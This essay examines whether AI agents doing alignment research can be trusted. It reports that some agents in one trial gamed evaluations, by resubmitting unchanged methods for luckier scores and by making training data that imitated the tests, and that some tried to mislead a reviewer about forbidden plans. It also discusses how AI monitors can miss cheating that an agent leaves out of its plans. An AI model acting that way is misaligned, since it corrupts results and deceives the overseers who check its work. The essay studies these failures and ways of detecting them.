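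Some of the safeguards resemble checks that earlier research lacked. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. A second AI system compared the paper with the code. These safeguards help people judge how the research was done as well as what it produced. Carlsmith notes that readers of human research usually have some reason to think the researchers were trying to get it right, and that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems.

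After the runs, an AI monitor read the record of each agent's work, including its written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had made training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fell into more than one group).

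The true rate of cheating could be higher. Many of the agents' written plans made the cheating obvious, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that left its reasons out of its plans would be harder to catch. The final reviewer was also the same model as the agents.

The agents' methods were also very similar. 98% of the agents trained the model on its own non-flattering answers to reduce flattery, and 95% used the same family of training methods to reduce power-seeking. In the earlier trial, agents without assigned directions also quickly settled on a few approaches. This is fairly direct evidence that copies of one system can produce highly correlated research, at least when they read the same literature and each other's results.

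*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports in an appendix that the chosen methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities had passed these methods because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A later version of the paper drops "reliably" from the title and says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. The overstatement was easy to see because the researchers had published these figures.

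Both trials are encouraging for "number go up" research, but they leave the main dispute open because people had already chosen what to measure. Most of the overturned claims went wrong when people chose a measure or interpreted its scores. An agent could have spent a week raising SAEs' interpretability scores and produced excellent-looking results without testing what those scores meant.

### Errors that nobody has caught

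Both the hopeful and the gloomy reading rely on a biased sample, because people can study only the errors that somebody caught. Tests that took little effort caught many of them, as we should expect, since people find those errors first. Any errors that can be found only with a laborious test or an idea nobody has had are still in the literature as accepted results.

The bias also affects the pessimistic argument, because a list of failures can't show how often experts are wrong. It does show that they can be wrong together about a prominent result. That is enough for the first premise, but it is no reason to choose 40% over 80% in the invented example.

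There is a standard way to estimate how many errors reviewers have missed. Two teams check the same papers separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 errors, so about 4 remain. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both teams were copies of one AI system, they would tend to find the same errors. If they had 10 errors in common, the estimated total would be 12, all of them already found, no matter how many errors both teams had missed.

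### Experiments on reviewers

Researchers could measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving them papers whose faults are already known. For example, they might show reviewers the December 2022 version of the CCS paper and ask what would happen if someone added random words to the prompts. Reviewers should also see results that held up, such as the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, because otherwise a reviewer who doubted everything would get a perfect score.

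Most experts already know how these cases ended, and the training data of current AI models includes the outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that couldn't have been in a model's training data, or older models whose training data ends earlier. For human reviewers, capable scientists from neighbouring fields might be the best available substitute. They would know less than the original readers, so they would probably catch fewer errors.

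Planting errors avoids this problem. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Carlsmith suggests similar tests for conceptual work, such as inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and checking whether AI assistance helps people notice them. Even 20 planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 40% one, since reviewers would find about 16 in the first case and 8 in the second.

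The same set-up could test each premise of the pessimistic argument separately. If training on approval makes errors harder to see, reviewers should catch a smaller share of the errors in work by a model trained that way than in work by an otherwise similar model. If shared flaws matter, a reviewer built on the model that wrote the paper should miss more errors than a reviewer built on another company's model. Researchers could also plant the same false assumption in ten papers and ask reviewers how likely the overall conclusion is to be wrong. A reviewer who checked each paper carefully but treated the papers as independent would greatly underestimate that likelihood.

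Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever plants them has to know that they are errors. The CCS team, for example, didn't know that their loss had other solutions. Experiments with planted errors also can't cover research that people can't follow, which Bowkis and colleagues expect if AI systems start to use their own concepts. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas and found them much quicker to check than to invent, so people can run these experiments now, while they still know the right answers.
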